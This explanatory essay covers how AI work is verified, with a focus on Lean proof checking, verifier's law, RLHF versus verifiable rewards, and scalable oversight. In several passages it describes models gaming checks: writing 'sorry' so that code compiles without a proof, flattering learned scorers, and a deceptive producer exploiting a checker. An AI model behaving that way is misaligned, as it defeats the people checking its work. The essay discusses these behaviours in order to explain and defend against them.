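# Checking AI work: formal proof, aesthetic judgement and the limits of oversight

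## What it takes to check an AI's work

Anyone who uses an AI system has to decide whether to accept its output. A computer program can settle the question for some kinds of work, but for others a person has to read the work and form an opinion. This difference affects which skills developers can train into a model and how well people can supervise a model that is better at the job than they are.

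A woman asks an AI for a formal proof, which is a mathematical proof written as code in a language such as Lean, and for a 3,000-word short story. She could have written neither herself. She checks the proof by running a program whose kernel, a small component that tests each step against the rules of logic, accepts or rejects it. She learns whether the proof is valid without having to understand it. To check the story, she has to read it or give it to someone whose taste she trusts. Taste here means the ability to tell better work from worse where no rule settles the matter. If two readers disagree about the story, she has no program that can determine which of them is right.

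In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take a computer, and published a Lean proof. Within days the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), published in Computational Complexity, that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead. Other researchers had already posted simpler proofs, so he had more than the Lean code to go on. A critic who had not read a short story could not review it by relying on other people's work in this way.

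### Between the proof and the story

The proof comes from a *checkable task*, where a fixed procedure can test the result and gives the same verdict whoever runs it. The story comes from a *judgement task*, where only a person or a model can assess the result, by weighing qualities for which no agreed procedure exists. Most of what people ask of AI lies somewhere between these two extremes. The *verifier* is the program, person or other model that accepts, rejects or scores the output.

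Checking software is more like checking a formal proof than making an aesthetic judgement, because a programmer can write tests, each pairing an input with the output it should give, and run any candidate program against them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a failed test is reliable evidence that a program is wrong, while a pass means only that the tests detected none of the faults they check for. For example, a sorting routine can pass ten tests and still crash on an empty list. Tests of this kind also can't show whether another programmer will be able to understand the code.

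Looking up the facts in a report is only part of checking it. Someone can look up each date and figure, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes factual question answering among the tasks a machine can verify, with a database lookup as the check. But a report can still mislead when every sentence in it is true if the writer left out a fact that mattered, so the checker also has to judge which facts matter.

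Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, make nearly the same distinction, between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks. They also separate tasks that people judge reliably from those they don't. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can fully specify what makes the answer right, yet people answer reliably. Saying what an experiment on one AI model implies about the safety of the next is also fuzzy, but people make systematic errors. The paper compares this to nineteenth-century physicists' widespread belief, despite a lack of evidence, that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light. It classes writing as fuzzy but easy for people to supervise, like the bus question. But there are many kinds of writing, and a reader who reliably spots a clumsy email may be much less reliable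 at judging a short story.

### The generation–verification gap

The woman with the proof could check something she could not have produced. A Sudoku is a smaller example. Solving one means filling a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9, which usually takes a lot of trial and error. Checking a finished grid takes 27 short, simple inspections, one for each row, column and box, plus a check that the printed clues are unchanged. The difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one is called the *generation–verification gap*. *Oversight*, a textbook chapter on supervising AI, uses the Sudoku to explain that people might be able to supervise very capable systems because the overseer does not have to repeat the work.

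How much easier it is to check work than to do it varies from task to task. Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much effort as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second, is good for people. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once the marker has an answer key, and a good set of tests saves a programmer from reading the code line by line.

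Computer scientists have a precise version of the question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking at its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300.

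Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P did equal NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Whether P equals NP is still an open problem, but Fortnow believes the two classes differ and does not expect a proof in his lifetime.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger claim about the same gap. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from three-part clauses. It held that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is below any such bound once $n$ is large enough. But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version achieving this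 bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm also gives nothing new for other well-known NP problems such as the travelling salesman. So the gap looks as wide as ever in practice, though no one has proved that it must exist.

### Whether checking is easier in general

Even a proof that P and NP differ would be weak support for the idea that people can supervise AI by checking its work. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has pointed out that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the proof would tell us nothing about problems whose solutions are hard to check. His counterexample to the broader claim that checking is easier than solving is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, since one line that prints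 a word will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it stops.

One commenter on his argument replies that the person checking does not have to settle every case. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.0000001 inches. Checking it would take precision instruments and perhaps a decision about what exactly counts as "tall", but the person can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, anyone who wants a program that halts can reject every program that does not obviously halt. This means rejecting some good work, but that hardly matters if the AI can easily try again.

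Wentworth answered that this underrates an adversary. A producer who wants to deceive will look for cases that only seem clear, so the checker has to cope with anything the producer might send. In security, for example, the defender has to rule out every hole in a piece of software because an attacker needs only one. The commenter replied that AI systems can point out holes, and that someone who is shown a hole can usually confirm that it is real. Jan Leike relies on the same idea in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he says that people are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code but have a much easier time deciding whether a bug flagged by a second model is real. Another commenter objected that confirming bugs one by one never shows that none are left.

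The reply is strongest where the checker can demand evidence along with the work. Instead of working out whether a program halts, she can require a proof that it does and reject any program without a proof she can follow. Proof assistants such as Lean work this way. Lean's kernel rejects every proof with a gap, even one a mathematician could repair, and whoever wrote the proof has to fix it. It is hard to see what evidence could accompany a short story and show that it is good in the same way. A reader who doubts a story can ask for another, but she would have to judge the new one herself, with the same doubts.

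Wentworth has since traced much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this point. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano, unlike him, thinks checking is generally easy, which would mean people can safely delegate a great deal.

### Verifier's law

Wei is interested in the gap because it affects training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the better attempts, so it requires a way to tell which attempts are better. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law. He breaks verifiability into five properties, and the proof and the story score very differently on them.

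| Wei's property | Formal proof | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, provided people agree that the theorem as coded is the one they meant | No |
| Fast to verify, ideally in seconds | Usually seconds or minutes, longer for very large proofs | Ten or fifteen minutes of a reader's attention |
| Scalable: many checks at once | Yes, given enough computers | Only with more readers, or with a language model whose taste is itself in question |
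| Low noise: the verdict tracks quality | Very low noise for correctness; no information about whether the theorem was worth proving | Noisy, since the verdict depends on the reader |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | No, only accepted or rejected | Partly; readers can rank stories, though in different orders |

The story does better only in the last row. For pass-or-fail tasks, Wei suggests averaging over many of them, so that a model that proves 40 theorems out of 100 scores 0.4. That works for training on many problems but helps little with a single famous one. Lean would check a proof that P and NP differ in the same way as any other proof, but a promising incomplete attempt would score zero, the same as gibberish. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A commenter on his post objected that the Kepler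 conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, must once have looked just as hopeless, yet mathematicians eventually proved it.

Wei supports the law with evidence from AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most are easy to verify, and models have so far solved them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because benchmarks cannot show how AI does on hard-to-verify tasks if those tasks rarely become benchmarks. The law is also difficult to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". It has done well as a rule of thumb about where progress comes fastest, and it is better to treat it as one.

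### Two kinds of training, and the problem of oversight

*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is training on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt by comparing the answer with a key, running tests or calling a proof checker, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tülu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets out, training in effect maximises

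$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where the first term is the average score of the model's answers $y$ against the reference answers $y^*$, and the second is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting too far from the model as it was at the start. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the major new stage of training that year, and said that models trained this way had learned to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone teaching them to. The *Guide* counts it as the method's chief advantage that a model cannot exploit the errors of a learned scorer when there isn't one. The remaining danger, by its account, is an answer that passes the check without being correct, and with one-sided checks such as software tests that is a sizeable exception.

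*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is for work that no program can score. People compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then use its predictions as the reward, since no team of people could read every attempt. A model can learn this way to be helpful or to write a readable summary. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, recommends avoiding RLHF and making the task verifiable if at all possible, partly because flattery can raise the score from a learned scorer but not from a test suite. It says that most of its own examples were chosen partly because they were verifiable. If developers in general follow that advice, tasks that depend on judgement, which are already harder to train, will also get less of their attention.

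RLHF also depends on people being able to tell the better output from the worse one. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI when people can't do this, or when there is too much output to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions with different emphases. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote about systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Adding staff would help if there were too few reviewers, but would do little if the reviewers were less skilled than the system. Researchers have proposed methods such as debate between two AI systems, with some progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company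 using one in production. Bowkis and colleagues explain that ordinary human review is a poor substitute because training rewards whatever reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain in a model's work will tend to be the ones its reviewers are least likely to notice.

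## How a proof checker verifies a proof nobody has read

A reviewer can miss a gap in an argument, especially when the author is good at hiding it. Lean's kernel works out exactly what a proof establishes, piece by piece, and compares the result with the theorem. This is easiest to follow on a very small theorem, such as this one from the MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026): if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true.

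### From source code to accepted proof

In Lean the theorem and its proof take two lines, where the symbol ∧ means "and":

```lean
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement. It means that for any propositions p and q, given a proof h that both are true, "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof.

Programmers use types to keep track of what kind of thing a value is. The number 7, for example, has the type "natural number". Lean treats every proposition as a type too, and the values of that type are the proofs of the proposition. So `h : p ∧ q`, which a programmer would read as "h is a value of type p ∧ q", also means "h is a proof of p ∧ q". A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every number is a function that takes a number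 and returns a proof for that number. Written out in full, the theorem is the type

$$\forall\, p\; q : \text{Prop},\;\; p \wedge q \to q \wedge p$$

and its proof is a function of that type. Logicians call an expression like this a *proof term*. The kernel finds the type of the term by starting with its smallest parts:

| Part of the term | Its type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | p ∧ q | The statement supplies h with this type |
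| `h.right` | q | `right` turns a proof of "a and b" into a proof of b |
| `h.left` | p | `left` turns a proof of "a and b" into a proof of a |
| `And.intro h.right h.left` | q ∧ p | `And.intro` turns a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of "a and b" |
| The whole function | ∀ p q : Prop, p ∧ q → q ∧ p | It takes p, q and h and returns the line above |

The last type is the same as the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had written `And.intro h.left h.right` by mistake, the fourth line would have had type p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected the proof. A human reader might let the mistake pass because p ∧ q and q ∧ p obviously amount to the same thing, but that is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

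Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, boils the language of proof terms down to six kinds of expression: variables such as h, universes (the types of types, such as Prop), named constants such as `And.intro`, functions, function types, and the application of a function to an argument. The small theorem above and its proof use all six between them. The working kernel has a few more, some of them only to save time. Each kind has a rule for finding its type. The rule for application is

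$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash f : (\forall x : A,\; B) \qquad \Gamma \vdash a : A}{\Gamma \vdash f\,a \,:\, B[x \mapsto a]}$$

where Γ is the list of variables in use, with their types. If f takes any x of type A to something of type B, and a has type A, then f applied to a has type B with a put in place of x. If a has some other type, the rule doesn't apply and the check fails.

Other rules determine when two expressions that look different count as the same. Freer and Subramanian define "n is odd" to mean that n = 2k + 1 for some k. Their proof that 3 is odd supplies k = 1, and the kernel confirms it by calculating 2 × 1 + 1. If the proof had supplied k = 2, the calculation would have given 5 and the kernel would have rejected the proof. The kernel also has rules for defining new types, such as the natural numbers.

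### What has to be trusted

Few people write proof terms by hand. Most use *tactics*, programs that build the terms for them, or ask an AI to write the tactics. One tactic, `simp`, searches for a series of simplifications that will finish the proof. Freer and Subramanian write the "q and p" proof in three styles, with and without tactics, and Lean produces the same proof term each time. The Lean manual describes a kernel that "does nothing other than check proof terms".

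The official kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++. The tactics, the search and the language model don't need to be small or reliable, because when they fail they produce either no term or one that the kernel rejects. Freer and Subramanian compare this to cryptography, where a small trusted program checks a certificate that may come from an untrusted source.

The kernel's verdict depends only on the term and the statement, so an author's reputation or a persuasive explanation can't influence it. A prover much cleverer than any mathematician might find proofs no mathematician would have thought of, but it would have to write them in the same few kinds of expression and obey the same rules. John Wentworth's worry about a deceptive producer, who looks for cases that only seem clear, therefore has much less force here. Such a producer would have to exploit a fault in the checking software or a badly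 written statement.

This also works for software. Freer and Subramanian give the example of a program that reads a list of "allow" and "deny" decisions and must refuse access if any of them is "deny". A tester can try a thousand lists, but a short Lean proof covers lists of any length. Amazon's Lean model of Cedar, its access-control system, uncovered four bugs that testing had missed. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic code into Lean and had two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, prove that it was correct. They did not need to trust either system, since the kernel checked every proof.

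They did have to make sure that the kernel had really checked each proof. A Lean file is a program, and compiling it runs whatever code its author put in the tactics. It may also contain the word `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. Lean records a `sorry` as an axiom, a proposition assumed without proof, and a command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on. Most mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list is a warning sign.

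The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The person who wants the proof first writes a file containing only the theorem statement. Comparator compiles the AI's file in a sandbox, where it can't damage anything, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the AI has proved exactly the requested statement using only approved axioms, and passes the term to one or more kernels for verification.

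### Checking the checker

The kernel's rules are local. To check one application of a function, the kernel needs the types of the function and the argument, whether the step comes at the start of a proof or three million lines in. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it by name without the kernel rechecking its proof. Anyone who has the files can repeat the whole check.

They can also repeat the check with a different kernel. A kernel is a program and may have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false. Carneiro explains that testing is not very good at finding such bugs, because they tend to occur in situations the developer never thought of. A second kernel by another programmer may have bugs too, but a false proof would have to get past both kernels.

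Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs 36 checkers on the same set of proofs, including 97 invalid ones that they should reject. One of its large test files is a formal proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which describe how fluids move. The official kernel accepts it, as do 26 other checkers written in languages including Rust, Haskell, Fortran and x86 assembly. Eight others decline to check it or run out of time.

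One checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, rejects the proof, but this is weak evidence against it because lean4lean also rejects six of the other 149 test proofs that the site lists as valid. The 27 acceptances also vary in strength as evidence, since several of the checkers are versions of one another and the Fortran one wrongly accepts six of the invalid proofs. Agreement between two carefully built kernels with no shared code is stronger evidence than a long list of acceptances. Acceptance by lean4lean would have added little, because Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes the checker as derived from the official kernel and likely to share some of its bugs.

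### Why a hard proof can be cheap to check

To find the proof of "q and p", someone had to choose `And.intro`, `h.right` and `h.left` from everything in Lean's library and put them in the right order. The kernel doesn't repeat that search. It checks only the finished term, so its running time depends mostly on how many steps the check takes. A proof that took centuries to find can take less time to check than a long, routine one.

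The arena's timings for the official kernel roughly follow this pattern. Mathlib, in the table, is the main library of mathematics in Lean, written by hundreds of contributors.

| Test file | Size | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 0.86 GB | 2.5 minutes |
| Navier–Stokes and Euler | 1.5 GB | 11.2 minutes |
| CSLib, a computer science library | 2.3 GB | 9.4 minutes |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 minutes |
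| A small file built to test speed | 0.0001 GB | 14 seconds |

The fluid equations were the subject of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but checking the file about them takes a third as long as checking Mathlib, much of which is undergraduate material. The last row is an exception to the pattern because a short term can require a very long calculation. For example, a one-line proof can require the kernel to multiply two enormous matrices. The time also depends on the kernel, and the fastest checker in the arena checks the same small file more than 10,000 times faster than the official one.

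Formal proofs are also much longer than the ones mathematicians write for each other. The ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, a term that Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) takes from a history of Lean. A human author can skip steps by writing "it is easy to see that", but the Lean version has to include every step. Until recently, the work of writing out those steps kept mathematicians from formalising most of their proofs, much more than the work of checking them did.

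### Thirteen million lines

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took a year to find a way around it. The proof published in 1995 was 129 pages long and relied on a lot of earlier work.

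In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic used a team of agents running its Claude model to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they finished in eleven days. The proof consists of 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem, and otherwise only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. No mathematician has refereed the full proof, and the published files have no explanatory comments. About a fifth of the lines are copies of declarations found elsewhere in the proof, so its length is a poor guide to how much mathematics it contains.

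Because checking is local, dozens of agents could work in parallel. Their platform, Prove2Me, keeps each theorem on a separate "card" and checks its proof on the assumption that the theorems it uses are true, so one agent could use a theorem before another had proved it. But if two theorems each depended on the other, both would pass. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the agents told the team to describe it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

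The team recompiled every card the next morning. A day later, they built the whole proof as a single Lean project, with the build set to fail if the proof used any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator then checked that the final statement was the intended one and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. Finally, nanoda, a kernel written independently in Rust and slightly patched to run faster, accepted every declaration.

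Anthropic also asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the code. Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem. He says in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer quickly ran out of memory, and that he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled. A full build on a machine of about that size takes just under six hours. That is much less than the months experts spent on Wiles's manuscript, though few people own a computer that can run the build.

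### A new theorem with an unreadable proof

Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, so the Lean proof did not change anyone's mind about it. The Navier–Stokes problem, however, was still open. It asks whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

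OpenAI also published a version in ordinary mathematical prose. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof call the prose "mostly incomprehensible" but see little doubt that the solution is correct. They criticize much about OpenAI's approach, including how little the result helps anyone understand the problem. Even so, mathematicians who could make little sense of the argument could learn that its conclusion was true.

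Researchers have begun to rely on proof checkers when deciding what to announce. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, published three results with Lean proofs that September and held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it. Computational Complexity describes Lean as a kind of time-stamp that lets mathematicians claim a theorem before writing a readable explanation.

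### The verdict as a reward and a filter

The kernel's verdict can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model receives a formal statement and writes a proof. The attempt scores 1 if the kernel accepts it as a proof of that statement from the permitted axioms, and 0 otherwise.

Checking a proof has two advantages over comparing a final answer with an answer key. A model can reach the right number by a lucky guess or bad reasoning, but the kernel checks the reasoning itself. The developer also doesn't need a key, because the kernel accepts any valid proof. A model can therefore practise on theorems that nobody has proved yet.

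Freer and Subramanian see the kernel's verdict as unambiguous feedback for training, but they warn that language models will look for ways to make their code compile without proving the theorem. A reward for compiling alone would soon teach a model to write `sorry` in place of a proof. The score therefore has to depend on the list of axioms as well, and the statement has to come from someone other than the model.

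Every attempt at a very hard theorem may score 0, but if the model breaks it into lemmas, which are smaller theorems used to prove the main one, the kernel can check each lemma separately. An agent can also get feedback within a single proof. With the right software, it can see after each tactic what remains to be proved, or try several tactics at once and keep one that works. Avigad and colleagues expect AI systems to routinely write formal proofs as they reason, so that Lean can filter out the bad reasoning. Anthropic says Claude already appears to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it might run a numerical simulation.

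The kernel is less useful for deciding which lemmas to attempt. Barring a soundness bug, it will never accept a proof of a false lemma, but it gives no warning that the lemma is false, so agents could waste days trying to prove it. In the Fermat project, other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone started on its proof. They caught several false ones but also made mistakes. About an hour and a half before the end, another agent objected to a lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer rechecked it and found that part of it was false. The reviewer had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation.

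Mathematicians can use the same filter on their own work. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that a paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations may divide into five or six parts that have to fit together at the end. He has an AI formalise parts of his papers as "checkpoints", which lets him take more risks with the rest. He learned enough Lean in about ten hours of classes to check that the AI had stated his results correctly.

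## What a checked proof does not guarantee

In his Xena post about compiling the Fermat code on Anthropic's machine, Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask when someone says a theorem "is checked in Lean", particularly if an AI wrote the code. Does the Lean statement match the statement in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Software can check the second and third and help a good deal with the fourth. The first requires someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean to read the statement.

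### A misstated Fermat

Buzzard's example for the first question is a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With slightly different names, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This seems to mean that if n is at least 3, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean lets people write down a statement without claiming that it is true. The author can fix it by requiring a and b to be greater than 0.

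This particular mistake would probably do little harm. Nobody could prove the statement, and after enough failed attempts someone would look at it again. It is worse when a mistake leaves the statement true but makes it easier to prove. Suppose the author had remembered to exclude 0 but had written "for some n" instead of "for every n":

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∃ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n ∧ ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
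```

Fermat proved the case n = 4, which is enough to prove this version. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, but anyone who saw only the name `Fermat` and that the kernel had accepted the proof would think the code proved the whole theorem.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a formal statement means and what people intended it to mean. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean can't check whether a statement is the intended one. In *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, Naskrecki distinguishes translating a proof into Lean from translating a statement. An AI that translates a proof badly usually gets an error message and can try again, but a badly translated statement may still compile.

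### How much there is to read

Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers, addition and powers, which Lean and its library Mathlib already define. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), and Buzzard trusts the library because human experts check it carefully. But anyone stating a theorem about something Mathlib lacks must first write the missing definitions. A mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means, even if its last line looks right.

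The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem about shapes described by polynomial equations, is an extreme case. Google DeepMind keeps a collection of conjectures written in Lean, and in November someone proposed adding this one. The statement alone needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, has a proof. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced that its AI system had proved the theorem in Lean. The final statement is a few lines long, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, so a reader could skip the rest. But Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed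 to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

A checked proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions but not others. If the definition of a sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it without a bug in the kernel. But if the definition of one of the infinite families were too loose, the list would include groups that don't belong. The theorem would still be true, just weaker than the one mathematicians know. It would also be weaker if the definition of "simple" were too strict, because it would classify fewer groups.

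People can also test a definition by proving properties that any correct version must have. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of it that produces any other number is wrong. As with software tests, passing doesn't prove that the definition is correct, since other groups also have 7,920 elements.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the release included Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and that more would follow.

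Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% of 722, so he may be counting theorems rather than papers in the second figure. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis from four days after the release, puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard has the impression that the company released the collection before some of the formalisations were finished. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself.

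*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the results closest to theoretical computer science and puts a "Lean" badge on each group of papers that has a formalisation. The badge helps readers find the code, but it doesn't show which theorem the code proves.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after it published them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Papers with Lean code are probably more reliable, since a kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but the withdrawals are weak evidence for this. All three papers failed because of a single error, and more than half of the collection had no Lean code. Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs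 needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not asked all four of his questions about many of the papers. He had no reason to think any of the papers would fail.

The closest thing to a full audit covers a much smaller collection, the 26 Lean files behind a website written by AI agents. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the agents applied Buzzard's questions to these files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but when the agents compared the website's pages with the files, they found 13 sentences that claimed more than the files proved. They corrected those and listed 20 more for later. In most of the 20, the file proved something about its own definition, while the page described the real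 thing that the definition represented. The agents were auditing work by the same kind of model, so they may have missed some errors that a mathematician would have noticed.

### A different proof of the same theorem

A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem without showing that the paper's own argument works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They take the polynomial

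$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

and the true claim that it is never negative when x is at least −1. Then they write a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for the same argument in Lean. It found the right factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who looked only at the kernel's verdict could easily have concluded that the original argument was sound.

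They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the code also give different bounds on a term involving pressure, and reach them by different arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches don't cast doubt on the main theorem either, because the kernel accepted a complete proof that uses the weaker bounds. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger bound in a new paper can't rely on the Lean code for it and will have to check the written argument herself.

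The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, so as to translate it faithfully into a formal language, is in general harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. This theorem concerns a procedure that would have to handle every possible text. A reader who finds a sentence ambiguous can usually ask the author what it means, so the examples are better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

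### Compiling and axioms

Code may compile under one version of Lean but not another. Two of the 26 files in Artificial Wasteland's audit had stopped compiling under newer releases, although nobody had changed them. A claim that a proof compiles should therefore include the Lean version number.

It should also rest on more than the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays beside a proved theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows those marks next to a short, nonsensical proof. Researchers at the security firm had found the fault that allowed this while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that handles text, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version. According to the Lean manual, the marks are enough for everyday work, but not for proofs that may be malicious.

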